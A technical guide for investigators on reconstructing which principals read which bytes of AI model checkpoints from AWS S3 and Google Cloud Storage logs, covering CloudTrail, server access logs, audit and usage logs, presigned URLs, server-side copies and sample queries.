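# Reconstructing Reads of Model Checkpoints from Cloud Storage Logs

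## What a checkpoint read is and which logs can record it

A trained AI model is stored as a checkpoint, the saved state of the model. Most of a checkpoint is weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Copying the weights leaves the original in place, so investigators of a suspected breach won't find a file missing and have to work from access records. They use these records to try to determine which principal received which bytes of which checkpoint, and when.

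A principal is the identity that a log records for the requester. It may be a user, a role or a service account (an identity used by software), and it often doesn't correspond to a single person. A read is defined by the bytes the principal received because a request can fail or stop partway, and because checkpoints are large and a reader may take only part of one. A tenth of a checkpoint will not run as a model, but it can still reveal details of the design.

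### How a checkpoint sits in an object store

Object stores such as Amazon S3, Google Cloud Storage and Azure Blob Storage hold files as objects. Each object has an address made of a bucket (Azure calls it a container) and a key, a name that usually looks like a file path, though the slashes are mostly convention. One file of a checkpoint might have the key `run-7/step-40000/model-00012-of-00200.safetensors`. A single checkpoint is stored as a few hundred separate objects with similar names. Each entry in a log of reads has one key, so the investigator has to group the keys back into checkpoints.

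The files are separate because the software that saves a large model splits it into shards. Hugging Face's *Loading models*, part of the documentation for a widely used model library, describes a typical arrangement. By default, the library splits any checkpoint larger than 50 GB and writes a small index file beside the shards. The index records the model's total size and maps each parameter's name to the shard that contains it. In the documentation's six-shard example, the input embeddings (the vectors that represent pieces of text) are in shard 1 and the output layer is in shard 6.

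The index lists every shard that a complete copy needs, so both investigators and intruders can use it as an inventory. Shards in the common safetensors format also begin with a header that gives the position of each block of weights within the file, so a reader can fetch a single layer without reading the rest of the file.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for download, show how large checkpoints can be. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, a model of 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. They total 1.56 TB, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Kimi K3 was then the largest open-weight model, according to Leung (2026) in *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*. Nearly all the weight files that DeepSeek lists for its V4-Pro model are 13.9 GB. The listing for an earlier Moonshot AI model, *Kimi K2.7 Code*, has 64 shards, typically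 of 9.81 GB, but the last three are 4.7 GB, 109 MB and 834 MB. When shard sizes vary this much, the number of shards read gives a poor estimate of the amount of data read unless the size of each shard is known.

Published models usually contain only weights, but a checkpoint from the middle of a training run often also includes the optimizer state, which training needs to resume where it stopped. Adam, a very common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every parameter, often at higher precision than the weights, so the optimizer files can be several times larger than the weight files. Running the model doesn't require the optimizer files, so a thief can skip them and still steal the complete model while reading well under half of the checkpoint's bytes.

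Training also saves checkpoints repeatedly, for example at step 40,000 and then at step 41,000. Shards in different checkpoints have the same file names and often the same sizes, so only the step number in the key tells them apart. Neighbouring checkpoints hold nearly the same model. An investigation that looks only at the final checkpoint could miss that someone copied an earlier one a week before.

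### From the bucket to the accelerator

Each shard of a model checkpoint starts as an object in a bucket. When a job loads the model, in many clusters a copying process first downloads the shard to a parallel file system such as Lustre, which spreads each file over many servers so that hundreds of machines can read it at once. The download is a network request to the object store, and the provider can log its requester, key and time.

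Once the shard is on the file system, the compute machines open it as an ordinary file. These reads send no request to the object store, so its logs can show only the original download, no matter how many people later read the local copy. Any record of these reads has to come from the file system or from the machine's operating system, which can log that a process opened the file.

The weights then pass through the machine's main memory into the memory of the accelerator, the GPU or similar chip that runs the model. No storage system takes part in this step. Any evidence of it is in the job scheduler's records and any process logs the machine keeps.

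Some jobs read directly from the bucket instead of through a file system, so all of their reads appear in the object store's log. Others leave extra copies of the weights. When a model does not fit in memory, for example, the Hugging Face library can write the overflow to a folder on disk under different file names. An intruder can also get a shard by reading the blocks of a disk snapshot, without requesting the shard by name. Any record of that theft would be in a log of snapshot reads, not in the bucket's log.

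### Kinds of event and kinds of request

Cloud providers divide their activity records by what an action affects. A management event records an action on a resource's configuration, such as creating a bucket or changing who may read it. A data event records an action on the stored data. *Logging data events*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives GetObject, the S3 call that reads an object, as an example. CloudTrail, the AWS service that logs such calls, leaves out data events unless the customer turns them on. Reads of disk-snapshot blocks are also data events, so CloudTrail can record the snapshot route described above.

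Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* makes a slightly different distinction. Admin Activity logs cover changes to configuration or metadata, while Data Access logs cover reads and writes of users' data, as well as calls that only read a resource's configuration or metadata. An entry in a Data Access log therefore doesn't prove that anybody read a shard, and the investigator has to check which operation it records. Azure's equivalent is the resource log.

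Management events alone can make a breach look better documented than it is. They may show that at 2:10 a.m. an intruder gave an outside account permission to read the bucket, but they cannot show whether that account then read anything.

Some requests concern stored objects but return none of their contents. A listing returns the keys in a bucket, usually with sizes and dates. A metadata request returns the size and other properties of one object. Download tools often send one or the other first because they need a file's size to divide up the download. These requests are therefore as common just before a routine job as just before a theft. If a log covers every type of request and contains only these, the requester learned about the objects but did not read their contents.

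A ranged read requests part of an object, from one byte position to another. Tools use ranged reads for large files so that they can fetch several parts in parallel and repeat only the part that failed. The user may not know this is happening. According to AWS's *Using S3CrtClient for Amazon S3 operations*, one AWS client for C++ programs splits a single GET operation into several ranged requests. A full read is therefore a set of requests, whether one or several hundred, that together delivered every byte of an object.

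Server-side copies are easier to miss because the cloud copies the object directly from one bucket to another, and the data never passes through the requester's machine. According to AWS, this is why the bandwidth limit in its command-line tool does not apply to copies. An investigator who searches only for downloads, or who adds up the bytes sent to outside addresses, will miss the copy, even though the shard is now in another bucket that may belong to someone else.

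The identity in a log entry also may not show who made the request. A signed link is a URL that carries its own authorization (a presigned URL in S3, a signed URL in Google Cloud, and a shared access signature, or SAS, in Azure). Anyone who has the link can use it until it expires. If the log records an identity for the request, it is the account whose credentials signed the link, and the account's user may have sent the link to a colleague or pasted it into a chat channel. Temporary credentials, the short-lived keys that the cloud issues to whoever assumes a role, cause a related problem. Virtual machines and training jobs can assume roles too. Two hundred machines can share one role, and an intruder who controls any of them can also make requests under it.

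### The size of one full read

Suppose a developer stores a 1 TB checkpoint as 200 shards of 5 GB each. That shard size is realistic, though somewhat small by current standards; Hugging Face uses a 5 GB limit in one of its examples. How many requests does it take to read the whole checkpoint once?

That depends on the download tool. The standard AWS tools split any large file into pieces of 8 MiB. For boto3, the company's library for Python programs, AWS's *S3 customization reference* lists a default piece size of 8,388,608 bytes, and AWS's *Source code for boto3.s3.transfer* arrives at the same number by defining a megabyte as 1,024 × 1,024 bytes. The default for the command-line tool, which AWS writes as 8MB, is the same. A shard of 5,000,000,000 bytes then divides as follows:

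5,000,000,000 = 596 × 8,388,608 + 389,632

Reading one shard takes 597 requests, 596 of them for 8,388,608 bytes each and one for the remaining 389,632 bytes. Reading two hundred shards takes 200 × 597 = 119,400 requests. Any listing and metadata requests add to this total. At the same piece size, a full read of Kimi K3 would take roughly 186,000 requests.

The number of requests in a full read can vary, so 119,400 is not a reliable way to identify one. A user who sets the piece size to 16 MiB needs 299 requests per shard, or 59,800 in all, and a simple program that asks for each shard whole needs only 200. Failures raise the number, since boto3 by default allows five attempts when a download breaks off partway. On several machine types built for AI work, which are also the machines most likely to be loading a checkpoint, the AWS command-line tool automatically switches to a faster transfer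 client that ignores some of the user's settings, so the division into pieces may differ. The number of bytes delivered is a much more reliable measure than the number of requests, because a full read has to deliver all 1,000,000,000,000 bytes whatever the tool.

A high request count can be normal. Hugging Face notes that in distributed training each process may load the model for itself. If 64 processes each read the example checkpoint straight from the bucket with the default settings, one ordinary restart produces 7,641,600 requests. A thief who read the whole checkpoint once would add less than 2 percent to that.

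To tell the two apart, an investigator needs to know which identity read the data and how much it read. Not all of the main logs of storage reads record both, even when the customer has turned them on.

| Log source | Names the requester? | Gives bytes delivered? |
|---|---|---|
| AWS CloudTrail data events | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon S3 server access logs | Yes | Yes |
| Google Cloud Data Access audit logs | Yes | No |
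| Google Cloud Storage usage logs | No | Yes |
| Azure Blob Storage resource logs | Only with some sign-in methods | Yes |
| Lustre changelogs | By numeric user ID | No |

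## Amazon S3: CloudTrail data events and server access logs

When a client reads an object in Amazon S3, CloudTrail can record the API call as a data event, and S3 can record the request in a server access log, its own log of requests to a bucket. Customers turn the two on separately, so a bucket may have both, one or neither. CloudTrail has more detail about the requester, while the access log has more about the transfer.

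The 1 TB checkpoint from the earlier example has 200 shards of 5 GB. A training machine downloads shard 12 in pieces of 8 MiB. The CloudTrail event for one piece would look roughly like the one below, which uses AWS's field names and invented values and omits many less relevant fields.

```json
{
  "userIdentity": {
    "type": "AssumedRole",
    "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/train-node/session-a",
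    "accountId": "111122223333",
    "accessKeyId": "ASIAEXAMPLE"
  },
  "eventTime": "2026-08-14T02:11:08Z",
  "eventSource": "s3.amazonaws.com",
  "eventName": "GetObject",
  "sourceIPAddress": "10.0.4.17",
  "userAgent": "[aws-cli/2.18.5]",
  "requestParameters": {
    "bucketName": "example-weights",
    "key": "run-7/step-40000/model-00012-of-00200.safetensors"
  },
  "additionalEventData": {
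    "AuthenticationMethod": "AuthHeader",
    "bytesTransferredOut": 8388608
  },
  "requestID": "9C41EXAMPLE7A02",
  "vpcEndpointId": "vpce-0example",
  "recipientAccountId": "111122223333"
}
```

### The CloudTrail event, field by field

`userIdentity` identifies the principal. The type here, `AssumedRole`, means that the machine was using temporary credentials for a role. The `arn` (Amazon Resource Name, AWS's standard form of identifier) contains the role's name, `train-node`, followed by the session name. Events from role sessions also have a block, omitted above, that records when the session began and whether its user signed in with a second factor. `accessKeyId` is the key that signed the request. Each set of temporary credentials has its own key, so this field can distinguish an intruder's requests from those of a job that used the same role, unless the intruder stole the job's key.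 Tracing a session to a person requires other records, which a later section covers. If nobody signed the request, the account ID is `anonymous`, as the sample queries in AWS's *Identifying Amazon S3 requests using CloudTrail* show.

AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* defines `eventTime` as the time the request finished, in UTC. `sourceIPAddress` is the address the request came from, and `userAgent` is the name the client software gave itself. An intruder can set the user agent to anything, so a familiar one is weak evidence that the request was legitimate. The address is harder to fake, though a proxy can hide the real one.

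`vpcEndpointId` appears when the request came through a VPC endpoint, which is a private route from a customer's private network inside AWS (a VPC) to an AWS service. It can be one of the more useful fields for investigating a theft. If every machine in a training cluster reads through the same endpoint, a request that uses the cluster's role but lacks the endpoint's ID probably came from somewhere else, as it would if someone were using stolen credentials.

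The bucket and key are in `requestParameters`. The example has no `errorCode` because the request succeeded. A refused request is also recorded as a GetObject event with the same key and principal, and only the error code (`AccessDenied`, for instance) distinguishes it from a successful read. `responseElements` can't be used for this because it is null for every read-only call. S3 generates a `requestID` for each request, which can be used to match the event to its entry in the server access log.

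AWS's documentation is unclear about whether CloudTrail records `bytesTransferredOut` for S3 reads. *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 2*, a 2026 AWS guide, lists bytes transferred among the things CloudTrail does not capture, but the same list item adds that the count "might be available" in `additionalEventData` for operations like GetObject. A later query in the guide adds up `bytesTransferredOut` for each user and labels the total as gigabytes downloaded, which would be pointless if GetObject events lacked the field.

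The sample records mostly support the query. AWS publishes a GetObject event in which the field is 28441 for a small file named `product-info.json`. That event comes from S3 Tables, a related service for tabular data, so it is indirect evidence for ordinary buckets. The samples for ordinary buckets in AWS's *CloudTrail log file entries for Amazon S3 and S3 on Outposts* have no byte count, but they date from 2019 and none is a GetObject event.

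GetObject events most likely have the count normally, but AWS probably doesn't promise it, since it describes `additionalEventData` as optional and its content as variable. Before relying on any total, an investigator should check how many successful GetObject events in the log lack the count.

AWS's current field lists for CloudTrail and the access log include no field for the requested byte range. Its sample GetObject event has only the host and the key as request parameters. A customer who tested ranged reads a few years ago reported on AWS's question site, in *How can I log byte-range information of Byte-Range fetches*, that neither log stored the range. AWS's reply only pointed to the number of bytes sent.

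This limits what an investigator can prove. The event above shows that somebody received 8,388,608 bytes of shard 12, but not which bytes. A program that requested the first piece 597 times would produce a total of 5,007,998,976 bytes, slightly more than the size of the shard, but would receive less than 0.2 percent of its contents.

### The same request in the server access log

Here is the access log line for the same request, wrapped to fit the page.

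```
79a5EXAMPLE example-weights [14/Aug/2026:02:11:07 +0000] 10.0.4.17
arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/train-node/session-a
9C41EXAMPLE7A02 REST.GET.OBJECT
run-7/step-40000/model-00012-of-00200.safetensors
"GET /run-7/step-40000/model-00012-of-00200.safetensors HTTP/1.1"
206 - 8388608 5000000000 640 35 "-" "aws-cli/2.18.5" - s9lzEXAMPLE=
SigV4 TLS_AES_128_GCM_SHA256 AuthHeader
example-weights.s3.us-east-1.amazonaws.com TLSv1.3 - - -
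```

AWS's *Amazon S3 server access log format* now defines 27 fields, separated by spaces. A hyphen marks a value that is missing or doesn't apply. The first nine fields are the bucket's owner, the bucket, the time, the remote IP address, the requester, the request ID, the operation (`REST.GET.OBJECT` is a read), the key and the text of the request.

The HTTP status follows the request. A 206 means partial content, so it marks a ranged read, while a request for the whole object normally gets 200. A 200 doesn't prove that the whole object left S3, because the server sends the status code before the data and the connection can fail before the transfer finishes. The next three fields help show how much was sent. The hyphen means there was no error, 8388608 is the number of bytes sent, and 5000000000 is the size of the object. CloudTrail events don't include the object size, so an investigator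 who has only CloudTrail must get it from somewhere else, which is difficult if someone has since deleted the checkpoint.

S3 also sends bytes in response to failed requests. One of AWS's sample log lines records a request that failed with a 404 error and shows 297 bytes sent, presumably the error message. These amounts are tiny next to a shard, but unless the analyst filters out errors, a principal whose every request failed would appear to have read something.

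The value 640 is the time in milliseconds from the request's arrival to the last byte of the response, and 35 is the part of that time S3 spent processing the request before it began to respond.

The hyphen after the user agent is an empty version ID field. S3 can keep old versions of an object when someone writes a new one to the same key, and this field records which version the request asked for. Most requests don't specify a version, so they get the current one and the field is empty. This rarely matters for a checkpoint with the training step in its key. But some training runs also keep their newest weights under a fixed key such as `latest/`, and the investigator then has to use the write times to work out which weights a reader received.

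AWS (2026) announced in February that access log lines would end with a new field, the AWS Region the request came from. If the training cluster is in Oregon, a read from machines in Frankfurt is easy to spot. A hyphen in this field is ambiguous. It can mean the request came from an address outside AWS, but some private connections also produce a hyphen, including the kind of endpoint our training machine uses.

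Customers can also add their own information to the access log. S3 ignores any parameter in a request's address that begins with `x-`, but logs it with the rest of the address. A company that writes its own download tool could use such a parameter to record the job number or byte range of each request. This would only help account for legitimate reads. An intruder using a different tool would leave the parameter out, though, and its absence would be a clue in a bucket where every routine read has one.

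### Matching the two logs

Both records contain the request ID, so an investigator can load the two logs into a database and join them on it. The pair above then becomes one row, with the access key, session and VPC endpoint from CloudTrail and the object size, status and duration from the access log. The investigator can also check the match using the access log's host ID, a longer string that S3 returns with each response. CloudTrail records it in `additionalEventData` as `x-amz-id-2`.

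Joining the two logs on time would be a mistake, because the access log records when S3 received the request and CloudTrail records when the request finished. For a single 8 MiB piece, the gap is under a second. If a program requested a whole 5 GB shard at 100 MB per second, the two timestamps would be 50 seconds apart, and other machines may have made thousands of requests for the same key in that time.

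Rows that don't match are important to keep. A CloudTrail event with no access log line may mean that S3 lost the line or hasn't delivered it yet. An access log line with no CloudTrail event more often results from CloudTrail settings. Customers can limit CloudTrail to certain key prefixes or calls, and AWS's guide suggests saving money by leaving out high-volume calls such as HeadObject, which requests an object's metadata. A trail (CloudTrail's term for a configured log) that covers only `production/` won't record any reads of `run-7/`.

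### Delivery and tampering

| | CloudTrail data events | Access log to a bucket | Access log to CloudWatch Logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual delay | About 5 minutes | A few hours | A few hours |
| Format | JSON | Text, separated by spaces | JSON |
| Integrity validation | Yes | No | No |
| Can deliver to another account | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can cover only some key prefixes | Yes | No | No |

These delays matter most on the first day of an investigation. Two hours after an alarm, an investigator can expect nearly all the CloudTrail events to have arrived, but many access log lines may still be missing. AWS's *Logging requests with server access logging* gives no upper limit on the delay. A line may arrive long after the request, appear twice, or never arrive, and the log is "not meant to be a complete accounting of all requests". AWS says that loss and duplication are rare, and that requests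 missing from the log may still appear in the customer's usage reports for billing.

A full read takes so many requests that losing even one log line can affect the result. If S3 drops one of the 597 lines for a shard, the access log shows 99.8 percent of the shard leaving the bucket, but this doesn't prove that the thief is missing 8 MiB. CloudTrail may have the missing request, though AWS's guide describes its delivery as best effort too. CloudTrail's `addendum` field marks events that it delivered late or corrected afterwards and gives the reason, such as a service outage.

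Neither CloudTrail nor the server access log lists events in order, so an investigator has to sort them by time before inferring which came first. Searching the access log can also be slow, because by default its files all sit under one prefix and a query has to scan all of them to find one afternoon's events. S3 has been able to file them by date since November 2023, and ramimac.me's *A Guide to S3 Logging* (2023) recommends using the date of the request, which suits investigators searching for past activity.

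Integrity validation lets an investigator check, with hashes and digital signatures, that nobody has changed a CloudTrail file since AWS delivered it. Server access logs have no equivalent, according to AWS's *Logging options for Amazon S3*. Anyone who can write to the log bucket could delete the lines about shard 12 and upload the file again. The traditional delivery route makes this worse because the log bucket must be in the same account as the bucket it covers, so an intruder who takes over the account may control both.

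Sending the logs to CloudWatch Logs, AWS's general service for storing and searching logs, partly solves that problem. S3 has been able to do this since 29 June 2026 in all Regions except those in China and the GovCloud Regions for US government work (AWS, *Amazon S3 server access logs now deliver to Amazon CloudWatch Logs*, 2026). The customer can then pass the logs on to a separate account, where an intruder in the first account may be unable to reach them. The customer can also encrypt them with its own key and have AWS mirror them to tables for SQL queries. Each line becomes a JSON record with named fields, such as `bytes_sent_size` and `object_size`, so investigators can find a value by name instead of by its position in the line.

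The CloudWatch route isn't any faster. AWS's comparison of the two routes lists the same delay for both, a few hours, although the announcement mentions "instant querying" and alarms. An alarm on unusual reads could therefore go off after the thief has finished. According to AWS's *Delivering server access logs to CloudWatch Logs*, the setting takes 15 to 20 minutes to spread through the system and covers only new requests. Ordinary access logging is also slow to take effect. For about an hour after somebody turns it on, S3 may log some requests and miss others. A security team that turns on logging during a theft will miss the earlier reads and may miss some of the later ones.

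### Requests that don't reach the log

CloudTrail does not record requests that fail authentication because their credentials are invalid, but the access log does. CloudTrail also leaves out requests that S3 redirected with a 301 code. It does record anonymous requests and requests from a valid identity that lacked permission. The omitted requests return no data, so leaving them out doesn't hide a read, but it can hide the early steps of an intrusion, such as an intruder trying a series of expired keys.

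When a VPC endpoint's policy blocks a request, S3 sends no record of it in either log, whether to the requester or to the bucket's owner. Such a policy might, for example, let machines in the training network reach only the company's own buckets. A blocked request also reads nothing, but an investigator would want to know about an attempt to move weights out of the training network.

Network activity events, a third kind of CloudTrail record, can fill the gap. They record API calls that pass through a VPC endpoint, and CloudTrail delivers them to the endpoint's owner. AWS made them generally available in February 2025 (AWS, 2025), and S3 was one of five services covered at launch, according to Wiz's *How to use the new CloudTrail network activity events*. When the endpoint's policy denies a call, the event has the error code `VpceAccessDenied`. These events are off by default, as AWS's *Logging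 network activity events* explains, and cost extra.

Which account receives a record depends on who made the request and who owns the bucket. Suppose an intruder uses account B to read a shard in a bucket that account A owns. AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events* explains that CloudTrail delivers the event to B as the requester and to A as the bucket's owner, even if A has no permission to read that object. Both accounts must have turned on data events to receive it. In A's copy, the account in `userIdentity` is B and the `recipientAccountId` is A, so a search for events in which the two differ will find every read by an outsider. AWS redacts or omits the entries for some refused requests. The access log goes only to the bucket's owner, unless the owner shares it through CloudWatch.

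An intruder who controls a training machine could read the weights with the machine's role, then upload them to the intruder's own bucket with the intruder's own credentials. Under these rules, the victim gets neither a CloudTrail data event nor a server access log record of the upload, because the intruder's account is both the requester and the bucket owner. Those logs show the victim only the read, which looks like any other read by that machine. If the upload passed through the victim's VPC endpoint, a network activity event could be the victim's only CloudTrail record of it.

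S3 Files, a newer product, lets machines mount a file system backed by S3. AWS's *Logging with CloudTrail for S3 Files* states that S3 Files doesn't log data events, which include reads and writes of files. CloudTrail records that a machine mounted the file system, but not the reads that follow.

### Directory buckets

S3 Express One Zone is a faster AWS storage class for data that applications read constantly, and a training team might well put checkpoints there. It stores objects in what AWS calls directory buckets. At first CloudTrail recorded only actions on the buckets themselves, such as creating or deleting one. AWS's *Amazon S3 Express One Zone now supports logging of all events* (2024) announced CloudTrail logging of GetObject and the other object-level calls on 9 July 2024.

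An investigator can still miss reads of directory buckets for two reasons. A trail set up for ordinary S3 objects doesn't record these reads, because objects in directory buckets have a separate resource type, `AWS::S3Express::Object`, which the customer must choose with advanced event selectors. The events also have a different source, `s3express.amazonaws.com`, as sample records from AWS show. Several of AWS's example queries keep only events from `s3.amazonaws.com`, so an investigator who copies one will find no reads of a directory bucket even if the trail recorded them.

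S3 access logs can be sent to CloudWatch only from general purpose buckets, so this route can't replace the events missing from a trail that left out directory buckets. AWS's sample events for directory buckets don't show the contents of `additionalEventData`, so we can't tell from them whether that field includes the byte count.

### Presigned URLs

A presigned URL carries its signature in the query string, the part of a web address after the question mark, rather than in an HTTP header as most requests do. For requests made with a presigned URL, the access log records `QueryString` instead of the usual `AuthHeader`, and CloudTrail records `QueryString` in the `AuthenticationMethod` field.

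When someone reads an object through a signed link, the principal in the record is the signer, but the IP address and user agent belong to whoever used the link. A read by `train-node` from a home internet connection, with a browser as the user agent, may mean that somebody signed a link on a training machine and opened it elsewhere. No log records the link's creation, because the signer's computer calculates the signature without contacting AWS.

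The access log may show when a presigned URL was signed. In AWS's current format, the URL's query string includes the time of signing and the number of seconds the link stays valid, and the access log has a field for the full request URL. If the logged URL includes those parameters, an investigator can compare the time of signing with other events on the signer's machine. Requests from many IP addresses with the same signing time would suggest that the link had spread.

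`QueryString` alone is weak evidence of a shared link. In a sample record that AWS published in 2013, a user downloads a file through the S3 console, and the logged address has a long encoded query string. The record lists the console as the referring page. A console download might therefore look much like the use of a leaked link until the investigator checks the referring page, which only the access log includes.

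### Server-side copies

When an object is copied within S3, the server access log gets two records, one for the read and one for the write. The read record has the operation `REST.COPY.OBJECT_GET`, so a search for `REST.GET.OBJECT` will miss it. It also includes the source bucket, the source key and the requester. AWS doesn't explain whether the record's bytes-sent field counts data that moves within S3, so the object's size is the safer measure of how much data a successful copy read.

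CloudTrail records the copy as CopyObject, so a search for GetObject also misses it. The events available to the victim depend on whose credentials made the copy. If the intruder used a stolen role from the victim's account, that account is the requester and should receive the event, which names the outside bucket. The victim's trail captures this event only if it covers data events on all buckets, and many trails cover only a list of the company's own buckets.

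If the intruder's account made the copy itself, using permission somebody had granted it on the source bucket, it is less clear whether that bucket's owner will receive the CloudTrail event. AWS states its delivery rule for a request to one bucket, and a copy involves two. A test copy between two accounts would show whether the event arrives. The `REST.COPY.OBJECT_GET` line is more likely to appear, since AWS defines its fields in terms of the source bucket and its owner.

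S3 can copy an object in a single request only if the object is 5 GB or smaller. For a larger object, the client must use a multipart copy, in which each request copies one range of bytes and S3 then assembles the parts. Most shards of DeepSeek's V4-Pro and of Kimi K2.7 Code exceed the limit. AWS's standard tools also switch to multipart copies well below 5 GB, so they may copy even a 5 GB shard in hundreds of parts.

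CloudTrail records each part copy as an UploadPartCopy event, and a final CompleteMultipartUpload event shows that the client asked S3 to assemble the object. AWS's description of the access log does not cover part copies. If S3 logs them as it logs simple copies, each part has its own pair of records. An investigator can allow for this by searching for every operation that begins with `REST.COPY`. The two records of one copy probably share a request ID, since they come from one request, so removing duplicate lines by request ID alone may delete the record that shows the read.

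### Adding up bytes by principal and key

The query below lists how many bytes each principal received from each key. It runs in Athena, an AWS service that runs SQL on files in a bucket, and uses the CloudTrail events table defined in AWS's 2026 guide.

```sql
SELECT principal, object_key,
       SUM(bytes_out) AS bytes_read,
       COUNT(*) AS requests,
       COUNT(*) - COUNT(bytes_out) AS requests_without_bytes
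FROM (
  SELECT DISTINCT requestid,
         useridentity.arn AS principal,
         json_extract_scalar(requestparameters, '$.key') AS object_key,
         TRY_CAST(json_extract_scalar(additionaleventdata,
                  '$.bytesTransferredOut') AS BIGINT) AS bytes_out
  FROM cloudtrail_s3_events
  WHERE account = '111122223333'
    AND region = 'us-east-1'
    AND timestamp BETWEEN '2026/08/14' AND '2026/08/15'
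    AND eventname = 'GetObject'
    AND errorcode IS NULL
    AND json_extract_scalar(requestparameters, '$.bucketName')
        = 'example-weights'
)
GROUP BY principal, object_key
ORDER BY bytes_read DESC;
```

For one ordinary download of the example checkpoint, the result has 200 rows, each with 597 requests and 5,000,000,000 bytes. The inner part of the query keeps one row per request, in case the log contains an event twice. The table requires an account and a Region in every query. Naming the bucket owner's account also avoids a double count when a company collects several accounts' logs in one place, because when one account reads from another's bucket, the read can appear under both. The date range is a day longer than the night in question because an event from just before midnight UTC may be in the next day's files.

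The last column, `requests_without_bytes`, addresses the uncertainty about `bytesTransferredOut`. AWS's version of this query skips events that lack the count and turns an empty total into zero, so a principal who read a whole checkpoint could appear to have read nothing. In this version, a value above zero in the last column means the total beside it is too low, and the investigator can use the request IDs to look up the missing amounts in the access log.

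Each row covers one role session, so a job on 64 machines may produce 64 rows per shard. Grouping by the role that issued the session would combine them, but it could also merge an intruder's session with the job's. Anonymous reads may have an empty principal. The query selects only GetObject, so finding copies requires a separate search for CopyObject and UploadPartCopy. AWS's sample events for directory buckets hide the request parameters, so it's worth checking first that they include the bucket's name. Both the bucket and the key do appear in the event's list of resources.

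## Google Cloud Storage: audit logs and usage logs

On S3, a single log usually records both who read a shard and how many bytes were sent. Google Cloud splits this information between two logs. Data Access audit logs identify the principal, but Google documents no field in them for the bytes delivered. Usage logs, which Google writes as hourly files for each bucket, record the bytes sent but have no field for the principal. An investigator usually needs both logs to work out how much of a checkpoint an intruder read, and Google documents no request ID that appears in both.

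### The two records of one read

Suppose a training machine downloads shard 12 of the example checkpoint with Google's command-line tool, which fetches the 5 GB file in 25 pieces of 200 MB. The audit entry for one piece would look roughly like this, with invented values and many fields left out.

```json
{
  "logName": "projects/example-project/logs/cloudaudit.googleapis.com%2Fdata_access",
  "timestamp": "2026-08-14T02:11:08.404Z",
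  "protoPayload": {
    "serviceName": "storage.googleapis.com",
    "methodName": "storage.objects.get",
    "resourceName": "projects/_/buckets/example-weights/objects/run-7/step-40000/model-00012-of-00200.safetensors",
    "authenticationInfo": {
      "principalEmail": "train-node@example-project.iam.gserviceaccount.com"
    },
    "requestMetadata": {
      "callerIp": "203.0.113.25",
      "callerSuppliedUserAgent": "google-cloud-sdk gcloud/548.0.0 command/gcloud.storage.cp invocation-id/abc123EXAMPLE,gzip(gfe)"
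    }
  }
}
```

`principalEmail` holds the email address of the caller, in this case the service account that the machine uses. Google normally logs the full address when a read succeeds. When Google refuses a read for lack of permission, it may hide the address unless the caller is a service account.

Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage* divides Data Access entries into the types `ADMIN_READ`, `DATA_READ` and `DATA_WRITE`. `DATA_READ` includes listing objects and getting their metadata as well as reading their contents. Listings are easy to filter out because `methodName`, the field that gives the operation, is `storage.objects.list`. Metadata requests are harder to filter out because they can appear as `storage.objects.get`, just like downloads. This is probably because Google uses one permission for both. Google Cloud's *Package google.storage.v2*, the reference for one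 of the service's programming interfaces, lists `storage.objects.get` as the permission required for the call that returns only an object's metadata.

The usage log has one line of comma-separated values for each request. The main fields for the same piece are listed below.

```
time_micros        1786673470400000
c_ip               203.0.113.25
cs_method          GET
cs_uri             /storage/v1/b/example-weights/o/run-7%2Fstep-40000%2Fmodel-00012-of-00200.safetensors?alt=media
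sc_status          206
sc_bytes           200000000
time_taken_micros  2000000
cs_user_agent      google-cloud-sdk gcloud/548.0.0 command/gcloud.storage.cp invocation-id/abc123EXAMPLE
s_request_id       EXAMPLE7A02
cs_bucket          example-weights
cs_object          run-7/step-40000/model-00012-of-00200.safetensors
```

`sc_bytes` is the number of bytes in the response, and the 206 status marks a ranged read, as on S3. The request returns the object's contents because the URL includes `alt=media`. Without that parameter, it would return the metadata. The URL and the response size in the usage log therefore both distinguish downloads from metadata requests.

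According to Google Cloud's *Usage logs & storage logs*, audit entries arrive within seconds, while a usage log usually appears about 15 minutes after the hour it covers. The 2:11 a.m. read above would appear in the audit log almost at once and in the usage log at about 3:15. A security team could catch a theft in progress with an audit log alarm for unfamiliar principals, but a usage log alarm on `sc_bytes` might go off an hour late.

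The customer chooses which bucket stores the usage logs. It must be in the same organization (Google's term for all of a customer's projects) and location as the bucket the logs cover, but it can be in a separate project, so an intruder who controls only the training project may not be able to alter the logs.

An investigator also needs the right permissions. Google's ordinary Logs Viewer role gives access to Admin Activity logs but not to Data Access logs in their default location. Someone with only that role could search for reads, get no results, and wrongly conclude that nobody had turned on Data Access logging.

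### Matching the two logs

Without a common request ID, the investigator has to match entries on the object, time, IP address and user agent.

| | Audit log | Usage log | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | `resourceName` | `cs_bucket` and `cs_object` | `cs_object` can be empty |
| Time | `timestamp` | `time_micros` minus `time_taken_micros` | The times may differ slightly |
| IP address | `callerIp` | `c_ip` | Google replaces some addresses in the audit log |
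| Client software | `callerSuppliedUserAgent` | `cs_user_agent` | Many machines send the same text |
| Request ID | None documented | `s_request_id` | Nothing to match it with |

The usage log records when a request finished, so the investigator must subtract the request's duration to get its start time. In the example, the request finished at 02:11:10.4 after 2 seconds, so it started at 02:11:08.4, within 4 milliseconds of the time in the audit entry. Real audit entries contain several times. One that a user posted in *Anonymous GCP API Hack Attempts against Cloud Storage & Other Resources* has two times about 8 milliseconds apart and a third about 0.8 seconds later, apparently from when the logging service received the entry. Allowing a margin of a second or two is safer than looking for an exact match.

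When a virtual machine has no external address, the audit log's `callerIp` field contains its internal address if the machine belongs to the same project or organization as the bucket, and only `gce-internal-ip` if it doesn't. Calls from one Google service to another over Google's internal network appear as `private`. Google doesn't mention these substitutions in its description of the usage log's `c_ip` field, so the two logs may disagree about the same request. For a private training bucket, `gce-internal-ip` is a strong clue because it means the request came from a Google Cloud virtual machine outside the company.

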